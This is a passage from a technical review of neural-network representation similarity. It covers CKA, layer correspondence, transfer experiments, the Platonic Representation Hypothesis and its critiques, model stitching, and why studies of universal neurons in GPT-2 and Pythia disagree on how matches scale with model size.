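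CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and about 10% for a random choice. Several measures based on canonical correlation, which ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, were right between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. Layers therefore correspond by depth, but some measures can't detect this correspondence.

Kapoor and colleagues found the correspondence with stricter measures, including soft matching of individual neurons. It held between networks with the same architecture and between ResNet and VGG networks. With the Procrustes mapping, it also held between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, which have different numbers of layers.

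Relative depth is only a rough guide to which layers correspond when one network has more layers than it needs. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network until it was eight times as deep. More than half of its layers closely resembled the last one, and the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through the network. A shallower network's final layer could therefore correspond to a layer near the middle of such a network.

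None of this helps determine whether late layers are more task-specific, because networks that process images in similar stages would have matching neurons at similar depths either way.

### Moving layers to a new task

Researchers have to change the task to test task-specificity directly. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports the classic experiment. It defines a layer's features as general to the extent that a network can use them for another task.

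They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet-style network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of the A network into a new network and froze their weights. They trained the remaining layers from random weights to classify B. If the copied features were general, the new network would do as well on B as one trained on B from the start.

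Freezing layers can also reduce accuracy because neurons in neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and new upper layers may fail to recover that arrangement. To measure this effect, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first $n$ layers of the B network, froze them and trained new upper layers on B. The task stayed the same, so any drop in accuracy had to come from separating the layers.

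| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from B to B | Copied from A to B | Main cause of the loss from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | – |
| First 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Separated layers |
| First 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Larger loss | Separated layers |
| First 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | Larger loss | Task-specific features |

Without the control, the drop in performance after copying four or five layers would have looked like task-specificity. Li and colleagues also found the fewest matches in the middle of their AlexNets. Features that depend on a particular arrangement of neighbours may be less likely to recur in another network, though neither study tested this. Task-specificity was the main cause of the drop only in layers 6 and 7, and Li and colleagues did not report matching results for those layers.

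Task-specificity depended on how different the tasks were. A random division of the classes leaves similar ones on both sides, with an average of six or seven kinds of cat in each half. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also divided the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. With seven layers copied, accuracy dropped by 25% for this division and 8% for the random one.

The late layers were still useful for new classes. When the copied layers could keep learning, the new networks outperformed networks trained on B alone, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Retraining layers copied from B for just as long brought no such improvement, so the extra training time doesn't explain the gain.

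A vision transformer trained on ImageNet provides some evidence against strong specialisation. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) kept its layers fixed and trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on each one. Accuracy changed from layer to layer in much the same way as on ImageNet. If the late layers had discarded the features that CIFAR-10 needs, CIFAR-10 accuracy should have lagged behind ImageNet accuracy near the output. But this is an easy test, because CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, which ImageNet also covers.

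### Networks with different training

Comparing networks that were trained differently can also reveal task-specificity. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with others trained on CIFAR-100, layer by layer, using test images from both datasets. The networks were similar only in their early layers. This supports the view that late layers depend on the training task, although the networks had learned from different images as well as different classes.

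The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes two further comparisons, both from 2021. In one, networks trained with class labels had intermediate layers much like those of networks trained without labels, but their final layers differed and emphasised the classes. In the other, convolutional networks and vision transformers differed in early layers and became more similar in later ones.

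| What differs between the networks | Early or middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random start only (convolutional networks) | High agreement | Lower agreement |
| Training dataset (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100) | Similar | Not similar |
| Training with or without labels | Similar | Different |
| Design (convolutional network or transformer) | Different | More similar |

These comparisons use different measures, mostly of whole layers, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. But the last row shows that agreement doesn't always decline with depth. Early layers depend heavily on how the network's design processes the image, while late layers depend more on what the network has to produce. So which layers agree more can depend on whether the networks differ in design or in task.

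To test this for individual neurons, researchers would need four classifiers of the same design, two trained on one set of classes and two on another. They could then compare pairs of classifiers trained on the same classes with pairs trained on different classes, measuring the share of neurons that match in each layer. If late neurons are task-specific, the gap in this share between same-task and different-task pairs should widen towards the output.

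### Why task-specific layers can agree

Networks trained on the same task may agree near the output because their late layers are task-specific. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) relates this to a process called neural collapse. Late in a classifier's training, pictures of the same class produce increasingly similar activations in the last hidden layer, until all pictures of tabby cats, for example, produce almost the same vector.

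Suppose that this process is complete, that all $C$ classes have the same number of pictures, and that the class vectors are equally far apart. After centring, the dot product of the activations for two pictures is

$$\begin{cases} a & \text{if the pictures are in the same class,}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{a}{C-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is a constant that sets the scale. These values depend only on the class labels. Any two networks that reach this state have the same pattern of dot products, and their CKA is 1, whatever their random starts.

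Trained networks only approach this state. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the penultimate layer of CIFAR-10 networks, the part of the activations shared between networks had about ten dimensions, although the layer had 64 units. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which suggests that the shared part mainly separates the classes.

Networks can agree in this way without matched neurons, because each network can turn its class vectors in any direction within the 64 dimensions. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the large groups near the output of their networks hardly divided into smaller matches. It is also compatible with the decline that Kapoor and colleagues found, if agreement falls through most of the hidden layers and recovers only at the very end.

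Networks trained on different classes would keep different distinctions, so their late layers should agree less than those of networks trained on the same classes. In related work, *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* measures how closely a layer's main directions fit a set of labels, and finds a closer fit in later layers. A closer fit was associated with better transfer to similar tasks and worse transfer to dissimilar ones.

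### Why language models may differ

Discarding information is less useful in the late layers of a language model than in those of an image classifier. An image classifier has to give the same answer for every tabby cat, whatever the background or pose. A language model also has a single task, predicting the next token, but that task covers many different kinds of problem because the text can be code, recipes or legal documents, and almost any detail of it might matter for some prediction.

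*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) suggests that this breadth encourages agreement. It compared models whose training tasks didn't overlap. Models trained on one task each agreed less than models trained on two or three, for which CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Single-task models were about as accurate, so worse performance doesn't explain the difference. A layer that has to support several tasks may need features that other tasks can use too. These models learned far fewer tasks than a language model does, so the result is only suggestive.

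Measurements on language models are consistent with this. Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-160M with different seeds on short sentences and found that agreement stayed high across the layers. The rotation and linear mappings gave nearly identical scores, but the one-to-one scores were lower, so the result mainly concerns whole layers rather than individual neurons.

Neurons in the late layers of a language model can be both task-specific and shared across models. For example, a neuron that raises the probability of year tokens directly helps with next-token prediction, but every copy of GPT-2 is trained on that task, so the neuron can recur in all of them.

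Models with different vocabularies have slightly different tasks. Pythia and OPT divide text into different tokens, so a late Pythia neuron that promotes a particular word ending may have no counterpart in OPT. This could make late matches rarer between these families than between copies of one model. OPT and GPT-2 use the same tokenizer, so one could check this by comparing how matches are distributed across layers for OPT and GPT-2 and for OPT and Pythia.

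### Which claims hold for which networks

The best-supported claim is that matching neurons and layers lie at similar depths in different networks. The evidence covers individual neurons in GPT-2, and whole layers in convolutional networks and small Pythia models. It doesn't yet extend to the largest models, because the depth analysis by Dravid and colleagues locates one model's matched neurons but not their partners.

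There is good evidence that matches decline with depth in the hidden layers of convolutional image networks trained from different seeds, though they may increase again near the output. Transformers do not consistently show this decline. Matches are concentrated in early layers in some Pythia and OpenCLIP models, but not at every size. The decline in ViT-B/16 was measured by comparing vectors without matching their coordinates.

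Late layers become more task-specific in convolutional image classifiers. The best evidence comes from transfer experiments, which separate task-specificity from the damage done by splitting the network. The effect is a matter of degree and is much smaller when the new classes resemble the old ones. The evidence doesn't establish a similar change in language models, and finding few matching neurons in their late layers would not be enough to show one.

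## Whether better-performing models agree more

Larger models usually perform better, so a trend in neuron matching across model sizes could come from size, performance or both. Even in the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same data, larger models predict text better.

A good fit to model size doesn't help, because performance may fit equally well. A language model's loss also tends to follow a power law in size. Suppose that for $N$ neurons it is $L = L_\infty + A N^{-\gamma}$, where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any model could reach. Solving for $N$ and substituting it into the power law for the match count gives

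$$R = cN^{\alpha} = c\left(\frac{A}{L-L_\infty}\right)^{\alpha/\gamma}.$$

The same match counts therefore follow a power law in the remaining loss, $L-L_\infty$. The curve doesn't show which of the two variables is responsible.

Separating the effect of performance from that of size requires models that differ in only one of the two. The main neuron-level example compares checkpoints of GPT-2 small, where the share of neurons that matched rose during training. Most other evidence on performance comes from scores for whole layers.

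### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, images and texts are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world that produced them.

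To measure agreement, they took each input and found the $k$ other inputs with the most similar activations in model A, then did the same in model B. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two models share:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathcal N_A(i)\cap\mathcal N_B(i)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $\mathcal N_A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$ in model A. This measure is usually called mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, but "neighbour overlap" is a clearer name. It differs from the rule for matching neurons because its neighbours are pictures or texts. Rotating a layer doesn't change the distances between inputs, so the two layers in the wheel and fur example have a perfect overlap of 1.

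Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. They grouped the models by their average performance on VTAB, a benchmark that tests how well a model's features transfer to other image tasks, and calculated the average overlap within each group. The stronger models agreed more with one another than the weaker ones did. But the models also differed in architecture, objective and training data, so the strongest models could have agreed more just because their training was more similar.

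The second experiment compared vision models processing pictures from Wikipedia with language models processing the captions. Overlap with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted text. Overlap with the vision model DINOv2 also rose with scores on Hellaswag, a test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, scores rose sharply only at higher overlap.

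In one case, more training on a task reduced agreement. CLIP models, which learn from pictures with captions, had the highest overlap with language models, but this overlap fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

Huh and colleagues suggested several causes of convergence, including model size and breadth of training. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Either cause could improve performance and agreement together, without one causing the other.

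### Stitching networks together

An earlier method tests whether one network can use another's layers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, froze both, and trained a simple layer $s$ to connect them. If $\mathcal L$ is the test loss or error, the stitching penalty at layer $\ell$ is

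$$\min_s\ \mathcal L\bigl(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\bigr)-\mathcal L(A).$$

A penalty near zero means that B's lower layers work about as well as A's own. A negative penalty means they work better.

In their convolutional networks, the connecting layer formed weighted sums of the channels at each position. To check whether this layer alone could explain the stitched networks' performance, they also stitched in untrained lower layers. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

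Stitching together networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts raised error by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching also worked between ImageNet networks trained with and without labels, raising error by up to about 5 points. Bansal and colleagues saw this as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representation.

They then varied training and size separately:

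| What varied | Values | Network that supplied the upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 | Trained on 10,000 |
| Passes through the training data | 40, 80 or 160 | Trained for 80 |
| Width, relative to the standard network | 0.25, 1 or 2 | A narrower network |

In each case, lower layers from the better network improved the weaker one. The networks in the first two comparisons were the same size, so this benefit doesn't require a larger model. The amount of training data mattered mainly in the middle layers, while the first few layers worked about equally well with any of the three amounts.

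Early layers can also agree when performance is poor. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on data with up to half of the labels replaced by random ones, then stitched these networks to a normally trained one. The first half of the layers from these networks worked as well in the normal network as its own did.

However, these experiments don't show that better networks agree more with each other. A network trained on 25,000 images can supply useful features to one trained on 10,000 without resembling another 25,000-image network especially closely. Testing this would require comparing pairs of networks trained on 25,000 images with pairs trained on 5,000.

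A low penalty can also occur without similar representations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy when the lower part came from a much later layer than the one it replaced. They suggested that the connecting layer was finding a different representation that happened to give similar results. The connecting layer can also undo a rotation, so a low penalty doesn't require matched neurons.

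### Similarity scores that rise with size alone

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise with a model's width and depth even when the representations have nothing in common. This calls into question part of the evidence for convergence.

The effect of width is easy to calculate for CKA. Suppose two layers each have $d$ neurons whose activations on $n$ inputs are independent random numbers. The true similarity is zero, but every chance correlation adds a positive amount to CKA because the formula squares it. CKA is then approximately

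$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With the 1,024 picture–caption pairs that Gröger and colleagues used, the chance level is 0.2 for layers with 256 neurons and 0.8 for layers with 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This tends to give deeper models higher scores, because they have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 32-layer models have 1,024.

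Gröger and colleagues corrected both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each picture was paired with an unrelated caption. They applied the same shuffle to all layers, found the highest score again, and repeated this many times. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores, counting the real one. The calibrated score is

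$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s$ is the real score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible one, usually 1. If a small model scores 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, both have a calibrated score of 0.2. The apparent rise came entirely from the threshold.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each score tracked the language model's performance:

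| Measure | Correlation with performance before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Neighbour overlap has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. After calibration, its trend remained, but a version of CKA that compares only short distances showed no agreement. Gröger and colleagues concluded that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and said that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

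Calibration removes the effect of model size on the score, but not its effect on what the models learn. The better language models in the comparison were still often the larger ones, so the correlation of 0.85 that remains after calibration can't be attributed to performance alone.

### Challenges to the calibrated results

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether neighbour overlap shows detailed agreement. With only 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the few other vehicles in the sample. With millions of inputs, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions about the same make for a language model.

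Koepke and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With 1,024 inputs, the overlap at $k=10$ was 0.135, so the models shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten. With 15 million inputs, it was 0.008. The overlap stayed stable only when $k$ was always 1% of the inputs. Its relation with language-model performance was much weaker with a million inputs, and even in the original setup the relation levelled off for recent models. Overlap fell less as the sample grew when both models took the same kind of input, which matters here because most neuron counts for language models compare two language models.

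The latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), challenges both critiques. Against the second, it argues that keeping $k$ at 10 while adding inputs tests agreement over ever shorter distances. Overlap therefore falls at least partly because the test changes. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that overlap was stable when $k$ was set to 1% of the sample, but it makes the fall weaker evidence against convergence.

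Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the highest score across layers can create a downward trend. For example, suppose one pair of layers has a real score of 0.6 and a chance level of 0.2, while another has a real score of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.5. The calculation uses the highest real score, from the first pair, and the highest chance level, from the second, which gives a calibrated score of 0.2. Calibrating the first pair by itself gives 0.5. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, their calibrated scores can fall even when their best-matching layers agree more.

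In the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend with language-model size kept its original direction. They consider it an open question whether whole representations converge.

CKA also measures more than chance agreement. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) used a debiased version of CKA to compare language models that were not derived from one another. Pairs of trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while most pairs of untrained models scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Training therefore raises similarity, but the comparison doesn't show whether well-trained models agree more than moderately trained ones.

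Shuffling the inputs can't rule out all misleading agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some apparent alignment may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. If two models rely on the same accidental regularity in their training data, their agreement will disappear when the inputs are shuffled, just as agreement on a real feature would.

### What carries over to neuron counts

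The problem with width is much smaller in the neuron studies because they use far more inputs. For independent random activations, the highest of 98,304 correlations is about 0.14 with 1,024 inputs and about 0.001 with 10 million. Tokens in the same text aren't independent, so the real chance level is somewhat higher, but still far below the 0.5 threshold for universal neurons.

The problem of searching many candidates does apply to matching neurons, because choosing a neuron's best partner is like choosing the best pair of layers, and larger networks have more possible partners. Dravid and colleagues' shuffled-input test addresses this problem much as calibration does, and it ruled out chance matches as the cause of the rising match count.

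A whole-layer score can rise while the share of matched neurons falls, even without a rotation. CKA gives most weight to neurons with high variance, so a small group of them can determine the score. In the invented example below, matched neurons have identical activations in both networks, and all other neurons are independent with a variance of 1.

| | Smaller networks | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
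| Neurons | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Matched neurons | 100 | 400 |
| Match share | 10% | 4% |
| Variance of each matched neuron | 4 | 16 |
| CKA | 0.64 | 0.91 |

With $M$ matched neurons of variance $v$ among $N$ neurons, CKA is $Mv^2/(Mv^2+N-M)$. The larger networks have higher CKA because their matched neurons vary more, even though those neurons make up a smaller share of the network. This calculation assumes unlimited inputs, so chance correlations do not contribute to the increase.

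Evidence that better models agree more overall is therefore compatible with a falling share of matching neurons. It also doesn't imply that the number of matching neurons rises, because two networks can have the same neighbour overlap even if their axes are rotated differently.

### Separating size from performance

Some experiments on whole representations have partly separated the effects of model size and performance. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that had to represent each picture with only two numbers. Two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but this did not guarantee similar representations. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The networks' predictions for individual pictures also differed considerably, so the result is weaker evidence about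 networks that give the same answers. On synthetic data, the same study found that wider networks had more similar representations.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models from the same family learned very similar representations despite having very different sizes, and that their performance differed only slightly. Their similar performance could explain the similar representations, but so could their shared architecture.

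The closest neuron-level evidence comes from attempts to merge networks. These methods pair the neurons of two networks, reorder one network to match the other, and combine their weights. According to the survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024), several of these methods work less well for narrower networks and for networks early in training. This suggests that width and training each help neurons match, but the test is whether the merged network works, not how many neurons match. A wide network might tolerate more badly matched pairs.

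*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) tracked such pairings through training in networks of a fixed size. The pairings gradually approached their final form, and the early layers got there sooner. Pairings from later in training also had a lower error barrier, which is the rise in error along the straight line between the two networks' weights. But the result depended on training settings such as the learning rate. Under one set of settings, neither of two matching methods found a pairing that removed the barrier, while under another, matching by activations did so throughout training.

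The comparison of GPT-2 small with the equally large Pythia-160M can't isolate performance either, because their training differed in several ways.

None of these studies counted matched neurons in finished models of equal size trained on different amounts of data. Researchers could fill this gap by training models of several sizes on several amounts of text, with at least two random seeds for each combination. Comparing pairs of the same size would show the effect of more data and better performance, and comparing pairs with the same loss would show the effect of size.

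Comparing models at equal loss could help separate the effect of size from that of performance. Suppose the larger models have four times as many neurons as the smaller ones, but their training stops when they reach the same loss. If the number of matches depends only on the number of neurons, growing as its 0.6 power, the larger pair should have 2.3 times as many matches. If it depends only on performance, both pairs should have the same number of matches, and the share of neurons that match should be a quarter as high in the larger pair.

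Researchers could run a first version with the PolyPythias models, which already have several seeds at each size, by comparing finished small models with earlier checkpoints of larger ones at the same loss. This would take less compute than training new models, but the comparison would be less controlled because the larger models would be partway through their learning-rate schedule and would have seen less text. To separate the effect of performance from that of the amount of text, researchers could keep the number of tokens fixed and corrupt a varying fraction of them, much as Bansal and colleagues did with image labels.

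## Why the studies disagree

Researchers have found matches for about a third of the neurons in some networks, about 1% in others and almost none in others. Larger networks had more matched neurons in some studies and fewer in others. The table shows how the main studies differ.

| Study | Networks compared | Matching rule | Baseline or null test | Inputs | Matches found | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
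| Li and colleagues | Four AlexNets, different seeds | One-to-one, correlation above 0.5 | None | ImageNet photographs | About 35% of neurons | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | VGG and ResNet networks, different seeds | Groups that reproduce each other | Untrained networks | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures | Almost no single neurons | Similarity near zero in deep networks |
| *Rosetta Neurons* | Eight image models with different designs and tasks | Mutual, five nearest | – | 1,600 generated pictures | About 50 merged concepts | Not tested |
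| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, different seeds | Best partner, excess correlation above 0.5 | Rotated layers | 100 million tokens | 1.2% to 4.2% of neurons | Count and share both lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | GPT-2 small, different seeds | As above, for each pair of models | Rotated layers | 5 million tokens | 5.7% at 300,000 steps | One size only |
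| Dravid and colleagues | Language and image models from different families | Mutual, single nearest | Untrained networks, shuffled inputs | 10 million tokens or 50,000 pictures | Counts shown in charts | Count rises, share falls |

The studies report different shares of matching neurons mostly because they differ in how similar two neurons must be to count as a match. Their disagreement about model size is harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues found about 18% fewer matches in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, while Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matches grows with model size. The different matching rules are a likely cause, but the studies also used different baselines, partner models and numbers of model sizes.

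### Two sizes are too few

Different size ranges don't explain the conflict. Dravid and colleagues paired the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, and the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with Pythia-410M. These GPT-2 models have the same two designs as those Gurnee and colleagues compared. The power law fits so closely that the match count must have risen from the smaller pair to the larger one. Matching therefore increases under the mutual rule over the same step in size where it decreases under the threshold.

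However, the fall depends on a single pair of sizes, and it becomes a rise if Pythia-160M replaces GPT-2 small as the smaller model. The two models have the same number of neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues measured both in the same way. The table uses the shares they measured to calculate how the match count would change between each of these models and GPT-2 medium.

| Smaller model | Its matches | Matches in GPT-2 medium | Change | Implied exponent |
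|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | About 1,530 | 1,253 | × 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Pythia-160M | About 460 | 1,253 | × 2.7 | 1.0 |

The exponents that Dravid and colleagues measured lie between these two. Neither row isolates the effect of size, and the second is the worse comparison because Pythia-160M also had different training data. But the two smaller models have the same number of neurons, and their numbers of matching neurons still differ by a factor of 3.3. The scaling results predict a smaller difference than that between GPT-2 small and medium, so an unusual training run or recipe could easily hide the predicted growth.

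### What a fixed threshold changes

Using a threshold makes the number of matches very sensitive to small changes in correlation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 halved the number of matches in GPT-2 small, and raising it to 0.6 removed more than half of the rest. With an exponent of 0.6, GPT-2 medium would have 1.8 times as many matches as GPT-2 small, or about 2,750, but it had 1,253. If its scores are distributed like those in GPT-2 small, a drop of only about 0.1 in every neuron's score would account for the difference.

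The mutual rule wouldn't register such a drop, provided that the neurons kept the same nearest neighbours. An invented example shows how both results could be correct:

| | Smaller networks | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 3,000 | 5,400 |
| Share of these pairs above a threshold | 50% | 23% |
| Pairs above the threshold | 1,500 | 1,242 |

The number of mutual pairs grows with an exponent of 0.6, while the number of pairs above the threshold falls by 17%. In this example, the larger networks have more neurons with a counterpart, but the typical counterpart is less similar.

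The threshold can't reconcile the two studies if the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues is right. The model predicts that the number of detectable features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ at every fixed threshold above $\tau=1$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of pairs with correlations above 0.6 and the number above 0.8 should both rise 1.8-fold between networks the size of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. If size caused the fall in GPT-2, the capacity model is wrong about how correlations change as networks grow.

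Checking this would take little extra work because Dravid and colleagues already calculate the correlation of every matched pair. They could discard the pairs below 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and fit the exponent again each time. A stable exponent would support the capacity model, but if it fell towards zero as the threshold rose, that would suggest that larger networks gain mostly weak matches.

### Whether the baseline could cause the fall

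The rotated baseline penalises neurons that carry much of their layer's variance, because these neurons dominate the random mixtures. Suppose a neuron in one model has a perfect counterpart in another, and the counterpart is independent of the rest of its layer. If the layer has 4,096 neurons and the counterpart carries 1% of the layer's variance, the best random mixture will correlate with it at about 0.34. If it carries 10%, the correlation will be about 0.77. The neuron can have an excess correlation above 0.5 in the first case but not in the second, even though the match is perfect in both.

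The count could therefore fall if variance were concentrated in fewer neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this directly, but they plotted the best correlations, the baselines and the differences separately. They describe GPT-2 small as the outlier in these plots. If GPT-2 small also stands out in its raw correlations, subtracting the baseline is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

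### Copies of one model and models from different families

Copies of a model that differ only in their random seed share every detail of their training recipe. For example, GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, whereas Pythia encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention layers. A GPT-2 neuron that responds to a particular position might recur in every copy of GPT-2 but have no counterpart in Pythia. Matching neurons across model families excludes such neurons from the count.

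This could explain why GPT-2 small has so many matches with its copies. It could also explain the different directions, but only if matches that depend on the recipe are more common in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium. Researchers could test this by matching the Stanford copies with Pythia models of the same sizes and checking which universal neurons still have a match.

Near-duplicate neurons are another possible cause, since they may inflate the best-partner count more in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium. But they could hide a 1.8-fold growth in distinct features only if GPT-2 small had 2.2 times as many neurons per matched feature as GPT-2 medium, for example an average of 2.6 compared with 1.2. That is a large difference, and Gurnee and colleagues found very few pairs of neurons with almost identical weights.

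The number of matched neurons may not fall with size. The reported fall comes from one comparison, differences in training can change the number more than the expected growth with size, and a fixed threshold turns small differences in correlation into larger differences in the number of matches. Dravid and colleagues found growth across many more sizes and models, but only when counting matches of any strength. Applying both matching rules to the same correlation tables, from several seeds at each size, would separate the effect of the rule from variation between training runs.

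### Candidate pools and hub neurons

The number of candidates affects the two rules differently. With 10 million positions, chance correlations are far too small to pass a threshold of 0.5, even among 2 million candidates. The mutual rule doesn't exclude chance correlations in this way, and would match about half of all neurons if the correlations were independent noise. Yet only 20 to 100 matches remained in the shuffled-input test.

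Hub neurons could explain the gap. A hub is the nearest neighbour of many neurons in the other network but can match only one of them.

To see how hubs arise, suppose that every neuron in network A partly follows one signal, such as how common the current token is, and that every neuron in network B partly follows a signal of its own. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the correlations of neurons $i$ and $j$ with their network's signal. After shuffling, the two signals are unrelated but still have some tiny chance correlation $c$. If the signals dominate, the correlation between the neurons is approximately

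$$r_{ij} = c\,a_i\,b_j.$$

If $c$ is positive, every neuron in A with a positive $a_i$ has the same nearest neighbour, the neuron in B with the largest $b_j$. For every neuron with a negative $a_i$, the nearest neighbour is the neuron with the most negative $b_j$. There are only two matches, whether the networks have 40,000 neurons or 2 million. Real networks have many such signals, which would produce more hubs. The number of chance matches would then depend mainly on the number of strong signals, which fits the shuffled test, where there was no trend with size.

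Hubs could also affect the real match counts. Suppose 500 neurons in A respond mostly to code and B has one exceptionally clean code neuron. All 500 may have it as their nearest neighbour, which leaves 499 without a match even if B contains a reasonable second choice for each. If hubs attract a larger share of neurons in larger networks, the match share would fall for a reason unrelated to how many features the networks have in common. Increasing $k$, as Dravid and colleagues did, only partly addresses this, because a hub's own list holds only $k$ neurons while the hub still appears on the lists of far more. Counting how many distinct neurons appear as nearest neighbours at each model size would show whether hubs become more important.

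### How much the inputs matter

Dravid and colleagues tested whether 10 million tokens were enough by matching Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B on samples of 1,000 to 100 million tokens. As the samples grew, the set of matched neurons overlapped more with the set from the previous sample. The researchers chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and compute, so the exact set of matches might still change with more text.

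Matches from small samples are unstable because chance correlations are large. Each of these models has 524,288 neurons, so with 1,000 tokens, a neuron's highest correlation by chance would be about 0.15, enough to outrank a weak but genuine match. With 10 million tokens, it would be about 0.0015.

Larger models may need more text than smaller ones if more of their neurons respond to rare inputs. A fixed sample would then miss more of their matches, and the number of matches would appear to grow more slowly than it does. But this effect would have to be very large to produce the sublinear trend by itself. If matches actually grew in proportion to network size, undercounting would have to increase nearly fivefold over a 50-fold increase in neurons to produce an exponent of 0.6. Dravid and colleagues tested different sample sizes on only one pair of language models, so they can't rule out a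 smaller bias.

They also repeated the image matching with samples of 1 to 50,000 images, using a diffusion model and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. By 50,000 images, the match count had levelled off and the overlap between successive sets was close to 1.

Whether the images were real or generated mattered somewhat more. The main image experiments used generated images, which might activate different neurons than real ones. Dravid and colleagues therefore matched OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with DINOv2 ViT-B/14, neither of which generates images, once on real images and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, generated images gave about 93% as many matches as real ones. About 80% of the matches found with either source were found with both.

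If real images gave 1,000 matches, switching to generated images would remove about 140 of them and add about 70 new ones, for a total of 930. A list of which neurons match is therefore less reliable than the total. The effect on the total is modest, since a 7% error at one end of the image curves, which cover a 15-fold range in the number of neurons, would change the exponent by less than 0.03.

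No similar test has used a different source of text. All the language studies in the table used the Pile, which includes code and scientific papers as well as web pages. The GPT-2 copies were trained only on web pages, so much of the Pile was unlike their training data. The share of neurons that match may be higher or lower on such text than on web pages. Repeating the seed comparison on OpenWebText would show whether this difference in text contributes to the high match share in GPT-2 small.

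### What a correlation can leave out or exaggerate

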